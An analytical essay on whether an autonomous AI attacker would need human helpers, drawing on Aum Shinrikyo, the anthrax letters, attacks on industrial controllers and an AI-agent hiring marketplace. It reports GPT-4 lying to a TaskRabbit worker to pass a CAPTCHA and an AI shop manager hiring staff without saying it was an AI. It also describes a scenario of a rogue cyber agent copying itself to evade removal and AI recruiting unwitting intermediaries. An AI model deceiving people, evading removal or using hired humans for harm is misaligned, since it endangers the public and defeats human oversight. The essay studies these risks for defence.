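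The cult's biological programme, the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run, apparently harmed no one. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* dates the first weapons laboratory to 1990. The cult tried to attack several targets that year but nobody noticed, and another attempt in 1993 led to complaints about the smell.

The cult's failure to produce a working biological weapon was not due to a shortage of people. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes in person, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for. An AI attacker might want the same arrangement, with a few accomplices and many unwitting intermediaries.

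Skill is a better explanation. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the main study of the cult's weapons work, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on the accounts of key insiders. When he presented the first edition, he said that this kind of work takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, but Bleek notes that he lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria, the know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down.

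The cult was also badly run. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, seems to have changed priorities on a whim. Members were fascinated by plasma guns, and several went to Serbia to search an archive for plans for an earthquake machine. The cult began producing material in bulk without evidence that it was dangerous. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about.

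Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, blames the cult's failure about equally on this bungling and on the difficulty of the task. He also thinks that if the cult had solved one problem, another would probably have stopped it. That makes it impossible to say whether skill or organisation mattered more. He warns against generalising from such an odd group, since a future group might be less inept.

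The answer affects how much AI would help a similar group today. An AI adviser can supply written knowledge and tell a leader that his plan makes no sense, although Asahara might not have listened. Practical skill is harder to teach from a distance because the adviser would have to see what a novice was doing wrong, and some of the agents at the San Francisco event in June 2026 could not recognise a coat hanger. Better vision or automated laboratories would weaken this obstacle.

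### One expert with a laboratory

The anthrax letters, which killed five people and sickened 17 others in the autumn of 2001, are nearly the opposite of Aum's case. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army research institute, sent them alone. He was one of very few anthrax researchers in the country with the necessary ability, and he had access to the source material. He had also been alone in the laboratory late at night in the days before each mailing, which was unusual for him at other times.

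No court tested this account, because Ivins killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that he had denied involvement and that his family and some of his friends still believed he was innocent.

If the Department is right, one person did what Aum, with all its members and money, had failed to do. But Ivins worked in a laboratory that the US government had built, equipped and staffed, and he had spent more than 20 years working on anthrax vaccines. An AI could give an amateur some of an expert's knowledge, but not the expert's access to a laboratory or years of practice. To use a person like Ivins, an autonomous AI would have to persuade or deceive someone who understands better than almost anyone what the material can do.

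The low death toll is weak evidence about how much harm a lone expert could cause, since the sender may not have wanted to kill many people. In two of the letters, the sender told readers to take penicillin. The Department's theory is that Ivins sent the letters because he feared the government would end his vaccine programme, which the attacks revived.

### The plots that are missing

All five attacks are in the table because they killed people and investigators studied them in detail. The table leaves out plots that police broke up or the plotters abandoned, so it shows that two men can kill 168 people, but not how often two men who try will succeed.

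Some failed attacks go unnoticed. Nobody outside Aum noticed its attacks in 1990, and we know about them only because the cult later killed people and its members talked. In 1993 neighbours complained and police took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

The missing cases probably make large plots look easier than they are, because a plot with more members has more ways to be discovered before anyone gets hurt. They may also make lone attacks look easier, since many people who think about violence never act. We can't tell which distortion is larger without a count of failures for each group size.

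The table omits failed plots, which matter more for predictions about AI than the plots it lists, whose attackers succeeded without AI. AI would raise the number of deaths mainly by turning failures into successes or by making successful attacks larger. If most of the failed plots collapsed because someone revealed them, better technical advice would not have made them succeed.

### When the need for hands is a strong limit

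When an attack takes only one or two people, the need for human hands does little to prevent it, even if the attacker is an autonomous AI, because the AI can approach a great many people and needs only one or two to agree. Much then depends on how many people are willing to do harm. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, argues that researchers pay too little attention to that number, and that a world of peaceful people with many terrible weapons would be safer than a world of psychopaths with a single weapon.

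The need for people strongly limits an attack that takes a skilled team months of work. The attacker has to find people with the right skills who either share the aim or do not realise what they are doing, and then keep them working without any of them going to the police. The Manhattan Project is an extreme case of this kind of effort, and Aum's biological programme is closer to the middle of the scale.

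A plot quickly becomes harder to keep secret as more people learn its purpose. If each of them has a one in twenty chance of giving it away, a figure chosen only for illustration, a plot known to two people stays secret about 90 percent of the time. With 20 people that falls to 36 percent, and with 200 it is close to zero. This calculation assumes that people act independently, which real people don't. Fortier kept his friend's secret, and Aum's inner circle had committed so many crimes together that leaving became difficult. An AI that recruits strangers one at a time would have neither friendship nor shared guilt to rely on, at least at first.

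The calculation counts only people who know the purpose. Unwitting intermediaries like the man in San Diego add much less risk, so a plan that needs fifty people who see only routine errands may be easier to hide than one that needs ten who know its purpose. Skilled work is harder to disguise, because people who can do it can often work out what it is for.

None of the attacks delivered by one person killed more than 168 people. The record therefore suggests that needing human hands does little to limit attacks of about that size. The only attack in the table that killed thousands took nineteen men who were willing to die and an organisation that had been training recruits before the plot began.

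## Can an AI cause physical harm through machines that are already online?

Software already controls a great deal of machinery. An attacker who gets into the computer that runs a pump or a circuit breaker can operate that equipment without hiring, deceiving or persuading anybody. People did the physical work years earlier, when they built the machine and connected it to a network. Such an attack is the most direct counterexample to the claim that software needs human hands to do harm.

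*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which compares different kinds of AI risk, says that AI agents could in theory run a whole cyberattack without human involvement, but that the path to harm is less direct than with a weapon such as a pathogen because the result depends on the target. Breaking into a computer hurts nobody unless the computer controls something dangerous or something people cannot do without.

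### How an intrusion becomes a physical effect

Much industrial equipment runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off. In a waterworks, a PLC might start a pump when the water level in a tower drops. An intruder who can change the PLC's program or send it commands can stop the pump or keep it running until the tower overflows.

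To do serious damage, an intruder has to reach the controller, work out what it controls, and keep the operators from noticing in time. The intruder also has to choose commands that are dangerous at that particular site, since a setting that would wreck one plant may do nothing in another. Plant owners can make this harder by keeping controllers on an isolated network, the air gap that Timothy B. Lee recommends. They can also fit mechanical safety devices, such as a relief valve that opens under too much pressure whatever the software does, and their staff can switch to manual operation.

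All of these protections have gaps. Attackers who broke into American water systems in July 2026 typically targeted controllers connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). Industrial security specialist Brian Proctor says in Greig (2026), *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, that many owners do not know their controllers are exposed, because an outside supplier connected them.

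Some safety devices are computers too, so attackers can tamper with them. In 2017 hackers installed malware known as Triton on the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware.

Manual operation helps only if someone notices a problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a July CISA advisory about Iranian hackers who altered controllers so that systems could become unsafe "without notifying operators of the anomalies". The Stuxnet worm had deceived Iranian technicians in a similar way more than a decade earlier.

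### What past attacks did

Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, is the best-known case of software destroying machinery. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while the technicians' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The attack needed nobody's help at the moment of harm, but the plant's control network had no internet connection, so an intermediary probably had to carry the worm inside, likely on a USB drive or a contractor's equipment. Journalists have reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence did this, and it is unclear whether he knew what he was carrying.

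| Attack | Physical effect | How long it lasted | Deaths attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2010 | Wrecked centrifuges | Months | None known |
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | About 200,000 people without electricity | A few hours | None known |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | Brief fuel shortages | A few days | None known |
| London blood-testing provider, 2024 | Delayed tests and operations | Months | 1, with other contributing causes |
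| US water systems, 2026 | Low pressure, some flooding | 90 minutes in one town, longer in others | None reported |
| British power plant, 2026 | Plant out of action | 4 days | None reported |

In Ukraine, utility workers restored the power by bypassing the hacked computers, as Lee describes in Understanding AI. The Colonial Pipeline attackers hit the company's billing systems but never reached the machinery that moves the fuel. The company itself stopped the pipeline.

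Attacks that destroy equipment are rarer than attacks that interrupt a service. Germany's cybersecurity agency reported in 2014 that hackers had caused massive damage at a steelworks, where staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly. In 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed to have started a fire at an Iranian steelworks and released a video of it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives two reasons why attacks that physically damage infrastructure are rare. Such attacks take so much skill and effort that perhaps only states can manage them, and they count as acts of war, so a state risks a full military response if it tries one. AI weakens the first reason by supplying some of the skill. The second applies to governments, but a criminal gang is harder to retaliate against, and a rogue AI would have no territory to attack.

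### Deaths in hospitals

Cyberattacks have come closest to killing people in hospitals, where attackers can do harm without controlling heavy machinery. Staff lose access to records and test results, and ambulances have to go elsewhere. In October 2026 an attack on a small hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, forced staff to work on paper and divert critical patients, though the emergency room stayed open, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026).

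It is hard to prove that such a delay killed someone who was already very ill. In 2020 a woman died after an attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf forced her ambulance to drive to another city. German prosecutors investigated a possible homicide but concluded they could not show that the delay had caused her death. In 2025, however, King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a patient had died during the previous year's attack on its blood-testing provider, and that a long wait for a test result was one of several contributing factors.

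Statistics suggest that individual investigations miss most of these deaths. Health economists at the University of Minnesota compared patients who were in American hospitals when ransomware struck with similar patients at other times. In 2023, they estimated that the attacks had killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Those deaths were spread over six years and many separate attacks.

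### What AI had changed by late 2026

In summer 2026, hackers attacked more than 100 American water systems in one month, by CISA's count, and officials suspected Iranian involvement. More than 30 of the systems were in Minnesota. In Braham, workers noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Nobody lost water, because the town's tower usually holds two days' supply. The city of Plymouth found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them, and ran the equipment manually.

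Some places had more trouble, including flooding and losses of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The damage depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. Officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. After the count reached 12 states, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported no widespread disruption to water supplies.

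AI played some part in this campaign, but it is hard to tell how much. In August five US agencies, including CISA and the National Security Agency, warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common family of industrial controllers. The agencies judged that the hackers were mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption, and wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools.

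The experts quoted in Sabin (2026), *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, think AI has changed how hackers prepare to attack these systems but has not fundamentally changed how they get in. Attackers might once have had to buy a controller or study technical manuals before they could do anything with the equipment, and an AI can now explain it to them. Industrial systems were safer partly because they were obscure, an unintended protection that AI now erodes. Alspach (2026), *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that the expertise and effort involved had often put hackers off. Alspach's experts add that AI also gives defenders new ways to protect such systems.

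*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test of how well AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, run by Proctor's security company, Frenos. Researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out all the steps to a set objective, in 2,520 attempts. Three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Among models with downloadable weights, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2 percent of the time and the best American one 5.2 percent. Downloadable models matter because their makers cannot cut off an attacker who already has a copy.

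Frenos tested planning, so the results do not show how many of the plans would have worked against a real plant with staff on duty. The company also sells security testing, which gives it a commercial interest in alarming results. But its researchers used a fairly simple setup and think better tools would have raised the scores. Jones (2026), *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, describes an earlier test that also found that Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

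On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, describes breaches and stolen data but does not mention damaged machinery. The FBI had already warned in November about ARTEX, an automated hacking tool. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), such tools automate attacks from first examining a target to stealing its data, but people still choose the targets and supervise.

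None of these warnings and news reports mentions a death from an AI-enabled attack. That is mildly reassuring, but tracing a hospital death to an attack can take a long time. King's College Hospital needed about a year, so any deaths from the attacks of autumn 2026 might not yet be public.

### A nuisance or a catastrophe?

Lee expected such attacks to remain a nuisance even if AI made them 100 times more common. There had been three major cases in 15 years, so that increase would mean about 20 a year. The forecast held up well in a partial test in the summer of 2026, when the number of attacks rose very sharply and the main results were boil-water notices, some flooding and a lot of extra work for utility staff.

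But his arithmetic is little help in estimating deaths, because none of his three cases had any known deaths to multiply by a hundred. The calculation also treats every attack as a separate event that people repair before the next one. Twenty blackouts spread over a year would be a nuisance to a country with good repair crews, but twenty at once in midwinter would stretch those crews and their spare parts across all of them.

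Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI agents that armed forces build to plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own could cause a catastrophe. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed over 200,000 people, is near the low end of what they call a catastrophe.

The argument is that states would probably aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because governments already use the threat of harm to civilians to coerce each other. A small country might also want one as a "dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. Fear of falling behind would push states to deploy these agents before testing them properly.

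Dubber and Lazar then suppose that a state loses control of its agent, so that a weapon once directed by people attacks autonomously. A rogue drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a rogue cyber agent could copy itself to computers around the world, split its parts among them, and replace any that defenders removed. Defenders would have to find every part to be sure the agent was gone.

Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. In 2025 they found AI tools for nearly every stage of a cyberattack, from researching the target to hiding inside its network. They judged that the final stage, in which the agent decides how to achieve its objective, was still the weakest. They also conceded that a large model split across distant machines would run slowly. Tools like ARTEX have since combined more of these stages, though under human supervision.

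One reply to the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile is that WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms from 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage even though they were tiny programs that could not adapt. This shows how far simple code can spread, but it is much weaker evidence about deaths, because the figure measures financial losses.

Dubber and Lazar give much more detail on how an agent might survive than on how it would kill people. Their one worked example is an agent that wipes an electoral commission's records shortly before a vote. To kill as many people as the tsunami did, an agent would have to cut off power or water to enough people for long enough that hospitals, heating and food supplies failed.

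They also understate how much the agent depends on logistics. Like the AI in Lee's virus scenario, it needs electricity and working computers. Copies inside a blacked-out region would stop when their backup power ran out. An agent that attacked one country from computers in others could avoid this, but one that blacked out the whole world would shut down most of its own copies.

The disagreement with Lee is about how long an outage lasts, how many places it affects at once, and whether people can restore the service by hand. Lee's examples are short, local outages in which workers could get around the damaged computers. Dubber and Lazar's agent could make an outage last much longer by attacking again whenever a utility reconnected its equipment. Staff would then have to choose between trusting the network and running everything manually for weeks.

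Many utilities probably could not do that. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd (2026), *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. Braham's water tower would also have run dry after about 48 hours. The successful recoveries of 2026 are therefore good evidence about outages of a day or two, but weak evidence about month-long ones.

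Dubber and Lazar's own remedies address this weakness. They want operators to divide their networks so that an intruder in a water plant cannot move on to the power grid, and to keep manual controls, paper records and other backups that work without a network. They admit that this is old advice that many operators have neglected because of the cost. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, similarly describes attacks by AI agents as big and hard to stop but "likely recoverable if we prepare".

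Lee is right about the attacks seen so far, and he would probably be right about many more similar ones. But a long, simultaneous attack on a whole region's power supply could kill thousands of people, particularly in extreme heat or cold. No attacker has come close to doing this. The main protection is that defenders can operate equipment by hand, which the attacker cannot do. Once a worker disconnects a controller and turns the valve himself, software can no longer control that valve. This works only where valves still have handles and the utility still employs enough people to turn them.

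### Why nuclear weapons are a separate case

A cyberattack on nuclear forces would not need to be long or widespread, since one launch could be enough and could not be undone. Writers on infrastructure attacks still usually treat nuclear command separately, because people stand between the computers and the weapons. Lee notes that the US military publicly committed in 2022 not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar cite public statements by nuclear-armed states that suggest a shared wish to keep AI out of launch decisions. They add that governments have discussed automatic retaliation since the 1980s and understand the danger well, but that nobody has given comparable attention to a rogue cyber agent in the power grid.

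This protection depends on governments keeping their word, and it would fail if an AI fooled the people in the chain, one of the routes RAND's team considered. The AI would still have to fool somebody, though, whereas it could make a water pump run by sending a false command, without anyone's agreement.

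## Can AI agents hire people to act for them?

Hiring a person takes longer than hijacking a machine, and the person has to agree. But a courier can go almost anywhere and pick up almost anything, which makes them more versatile than a machine built for one job, such as a water pump. Many people also take paid work without asking what it is for, so an AI attacker could look in an ordinary job market for people who would help unknowingly.

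The idea became famous in March 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a research group whose evaluation team later became METR. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, partly as a joke, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

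The test showed that a language model could invent a plausible lie to get a stranger's help, but not that it could hire anyone by itself. Researchers directed the model to TaskRabbit and operated the website for it, and the worker could do the task from a desk. The Center found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at gathering resources and copying themselves without help.

AI agents can now use websites without a researcher at the keyboard, and several marketplaces have opened with agents as their intended customers.

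### A hire, step by step

The best known of these marketplaces is RentAHuman. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). People create profiles with their skills, location and rates. Customers post tasks, which the site calls bounties, through the website or directly from software.

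To hire people through RentAHuman, an agent needs an account and an API key (a long password that lets software use a service directly), according to Sazabi's *RentAHuman*, a guide to connecting one company's agent to the site. An agent doesn't need a body to get either, and a capable one could probably fill in the form. Rival sites differ in how closely they check their customers. On Human Pages, according to Glama's *mcp-humanpages*, agents that registered during the launch became active automatically, and identity verification was optional. At RentHuman, a Russian site, staff approve each key by hand, usually within a day.

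Payment is the hardest step for an agent to complete without a human account holder. RentAHuman holds the customer's payment in escrow until the customer approves the work. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* reports that customers can fund the escrow by card or with USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to stay worth one US dollar). A card can be traced to a person or company whose identity a bank has checked. A stablecoin wallet is little more than a secret key, so software can create one in a moment without proof of identity.

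The agent still has to fund the wallet. Exchanges that turn ordinary money into stablecoins generally check who their customers are, so an agent without a human backer would have to earn the coins, steal them or persuade someone to send them. Stablecoin issuers can also freeze tokens, and most payments stay on a public ledger that investigators can read.

New payment systems for agents differ in how much identification they require. One of them, x402, lets software pay for something during an ordinary web request. BOTCHA, a service that issues access tokens to agents, uses it to charge a tenth of a cent in USDC. BOTCHA also supports Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a shop can recognise it. An attacker would prefer to pay without a signature. Neither system lets a customer check whether a worker has done the job. IETF's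 *VCAP* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, notes that there is no common method for escrow, proof of delivery or disputes even when agents hire other agents, so each marketplace creates its own.

An AI agent can post a task and choose a worker with almost no human help. It can write the advertisement, set a price and search worker profiles by skill, location and hourly rate. On its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, RentAHuman invites customers to let their agent match them with a worker.

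The worker then sends proof, often a photograph or location data, which can trigger payment automatically, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. This works for simple errands, since a photograph can show that somebody stood outside a particular shop. A photograph is much weaker evidence that they assembled something correctly, and workers can fake photographs. The agents in San Francisco that could not recognise a coat hanger would have been bad at using photographs to check either a worker's location or their assembly work.

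Finally, the customer releases the money. Sazabi's agent can do this itself unless its owner has switched off the payment tools. Parolari (2026) points out in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* that RentAHuman's documentation also provides for a person to supervise and approve payments. Such controls would restrain an agent that started pursuing its own aims while working for an honest owner. They would not stop an owner who wants the attack, since he can choose not to use them.

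An AI agent can do every step of a hire if it has an account and some money. Usually someone has given it these, though it may also find a way to get them itself. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) observes that no legal system recognises the agent as a person, and that there is generally a company or developer behind it. That leaves open who would be held responsible for a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents could commit physical crimes through workers hired this way.

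### What people and agents asked for

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports the first measurements of such a marketplace, RentAHuman. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site opened, the two researchers downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings. Each researcher independently read every listing and marked whether it was a security concern and, if so, what kind.

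They agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on the first question and 0.81 on the second, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They discussed the 24 listings they disagreed about and treated a listing as harmless if they still could not agree. They ended up with six classes of abuse.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
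| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting round login codes | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passwords |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

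Most of this abuse is ordinary internet fraud, and people were buying this kind of help long before AI agents could. Mehta and Deshkumar cite older research in which about 30 percent of the jobs on Freelancer.com, a conventional freelance site, involved similar abuse, a higher share than on RentAHuman.

Reconnaissance is the largest class and the most relevant to physical attacks, although much of it looks innocent. Seven of the twelve listings came from an automated system and were for people to phone an organisation and report what they heard. Another was for photographs of a glacier with location data attached. One from an agent called Clawdia was for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. A more worrying listing was for workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face.

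Mehta and Deshkumar include such harmless errands because a worker sees only the immediate instruction. Somebody asked to confirm opening hours cannot know whether the answer will be used for a travel guide or a burglary. This is a weakness, but it exists with any employer who gives no reasons, and the study found no listing that was part of a violent plot.

The median price of $25 is for all the listings, excluding two jokes priced at about a million dollars each. The paper's abstract gives it as the price of the abuse, but the abusive listings were mostly cheaper, with medians of $13 or less in four of the six classes.

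Some of the fraud could also help an agent that cannot pass an identity check. Several listings offered money for accounts that people would open and verify themselves, including accounts at financial platforms, and an agent may be able to pay for accounts in the same way. However, the person who opened the account becomes another witness, and can close it or go to the police.

### Would simple screening work?

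After labelling 303 listings, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules and applied them to the same listings. The rules covered signs such as requests to create accounts, invitations to continue the conversation on another app, and large numbers of very low-paid openings. They flagged 52 listings, and the researchers judged only one of those harmless. RentAHuman seemed to have no screening at the time, as listings that asked for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for their full term.

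The rules raised only one false alarm in 303 listings, but the researchers had read all of those listings before writing the rules, so the rules would probably make more mistakes on new ones. The counts are also inconsistent, since the rules reportedly caught 51 cases of abuse but the six classes add up to only 35.

Such screening could remove much of the crude fraud at little cost, though Mehta and Deshkumar concede that a careful fraudster could reword a listing to escape it. It would help much less against a physical attack broken into errands. "Collect this parcel and leave it at the desk" contains no suspicious words, whatever is in the parcel. To catch such a plan, a site would have to link several errands to one customer, who could spread them across different accounts or sites. Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend limits on how fast an account can post, human approval for risky listings,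 and accurate labels that tell workers when software is hiring them. These measures would at least slow an agent down and give workers a reason to ask questions.

### Hardly anyone got hired

The 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total, as a single listing can seek many workers. The paper gives three incompatible accounts of how many were filled. According to the text, 295 listings (97.4 percent) were wholly or partly filled. One table shows only 85 listings as assigned, completed or partly filled, with most of the rest still open. Another table puts the share of filled places at 0.8 percent.

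The figure of 97.4 percent is almost certainly a mistake. In the same passage, nine listings account for 194 of the 295, which makes sense only if the 295 are places. In that case, workers had filled 2.4 percent of the places. Whether the true figure is 2.4 or 0.8 percent, nearly all the places were empty.

The paper also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table. The table is more likely to be right, because its figures for each way of posting add up to its total. The paper describes the 14 listings that needed someone physically present as 8.3 percent of the sample, but 14 out of 303 is 4.6 percent, and 8.3 percent would be about 25 listings. Even 25 is a small number for a site meant to let software hire people to act in the physical world.

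Even with the lower count of applications and the higher count of filled places, there were about 100 applications per filled place. Strangers were very willing to work for an unknown customer on a new website, but the customers failed to follow through.

Some completed work may not have been counted. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect this was common, since 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed had no filled places. Customers can get unpaid work this way when the job takes one click. Few people would drive a heavy box across a city before being accepted, and those who did would be more likely to complain if they weren't paid.

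### How many of the customers were AI agents?

Software posted 99 of the 303 listings (32.7 percent) directly through programmatic channels. Of these, 52 used an API key and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside services. RentAHuman assigned a different type of identifier to each channel, so customers could not easily disguise which one they had used.

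A person can write a short program that posts listings, so "programmatic" posting does not show that an AI decided anything. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Others reused the same template, or told workers to send results to an address that exists only on the user's own computer. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake, which would have kept the results from arriving.

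Eight months later, a different count seemed to show far fewer agents. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an article in El País, reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings. Of these, 676 (87 percent) were labelled "human", 72 (9 percent) as coming from an agent or bot, and 31 "other".

These figures don't show that the agents' share fell from a third to a tenth, because the two studies measured it differently. Mehta and Deshkumar counted the channel through which each listing arrived, while YeckehZaare counted labels set by the user or the platform, which he warned can't be verified from the public data. The labels were useless for identifying agents in February, when they described 300 of the 303 listings as human, including all 99 that had come through programmatic channels.

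The labels may have become more accurate since then, but neither number measures how often an AI chose to hire someone without a person asking it to. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. If so, most listings would count as human-directed in the sense used here, even when software fills in the form.

### Profiles and paid work

RentAHuman's home page advertises more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries but doesn't list the number of completed jobs. The site had already reported 539,000 registered workers two weeks after it opened, so most people signed up during the first wave of publicity, and many may never have come back. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that early on, when the site claimed more than 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Landes also describes a $40 offer to collect a parcel that drew 30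 applicants, but the parcel stayed uncollected.

According to the founder's profile on *RentAHuman*, a page run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company had 500,000 users and monthly revenue of $20,000 after two weeks, or four cents per user a month.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services for two days and earned nothing. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, and never heard back. According to Futurism's *Boss Moves*, he was then accepted almost at once for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, but the job turned out to be publicity for an AI start-up and he lost interest. Parolari reports that other users have received few offers or struggled to get paid.

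Completed jobs tend to be small. To make a point, the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler paid someone $70 in October to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign falsely saying that an AI had hired them. Pérez Colomé adds that only about half of the jobs on the site need a physical body, and that marketing campaigns are the most common.

A stranger job in Porto is more informative about attackers. The listing offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it. It gave no reason, and somebody did it. We can't estimate from one case how many people would refuse, and walking in circles is plainly harmless. Still, the case shows that a customer who wants a short, odd errand done in a particular place may not need a cover story.

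### Shops and cafés with an AI manager

An attacker can also hire people outside specialist marketplaces. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has let AI agents hire staff through the same channels as any small business, and its experiments lasted long enough to show what happens after people are hired.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna* adds that Luna had a company credit card, a phone, email and access to the security cameras. Luna found painters on Yelp, advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed people by phone and hired two full-time employees. It did not tell the applicants that it was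 an AI.

The company also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona with a budget of about $21,000. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, sifted applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, all by itself. An agent can therefore recruit people, at least for a normal job that pays a normal wage.

Managing the staff went less well. In its first week of ordering stock, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of what followed. Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the baristas had to explain that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually put its odder purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the Hall of Shame.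 *The barista is human* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

Luna's mistakes were similar. KTVU mentions muddled work schedules and large, unnecessary orders. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan after making a mistake in a website's list of countries, and wrongly told a journalist that the shop sold tea. When two customers tried to buy some mugs, Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop could not take their money because nobody had authorised it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes about two weeks of emails, contradictory instructions and broken payment links, after which the mugs arrived damaged. Luna did dismiss a worker, as the headline says, but only after a reminder of its own rules.

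These errors would matter more in an attack than in a café. Baristas who receive 120 useless eggs can carry on working, but an attacker's helpers might have only one chance to do a job properly. Workers who find their instructions ridiculous also tell their friends or display the evidence, which could expose the plan. The café staff supplied much of the common sense, and could correct Mona because they knew how a café was supposed to work. Unwitting intermediaries couldn't make the same kind of corrections because they wouldn't know the plan's purpose.

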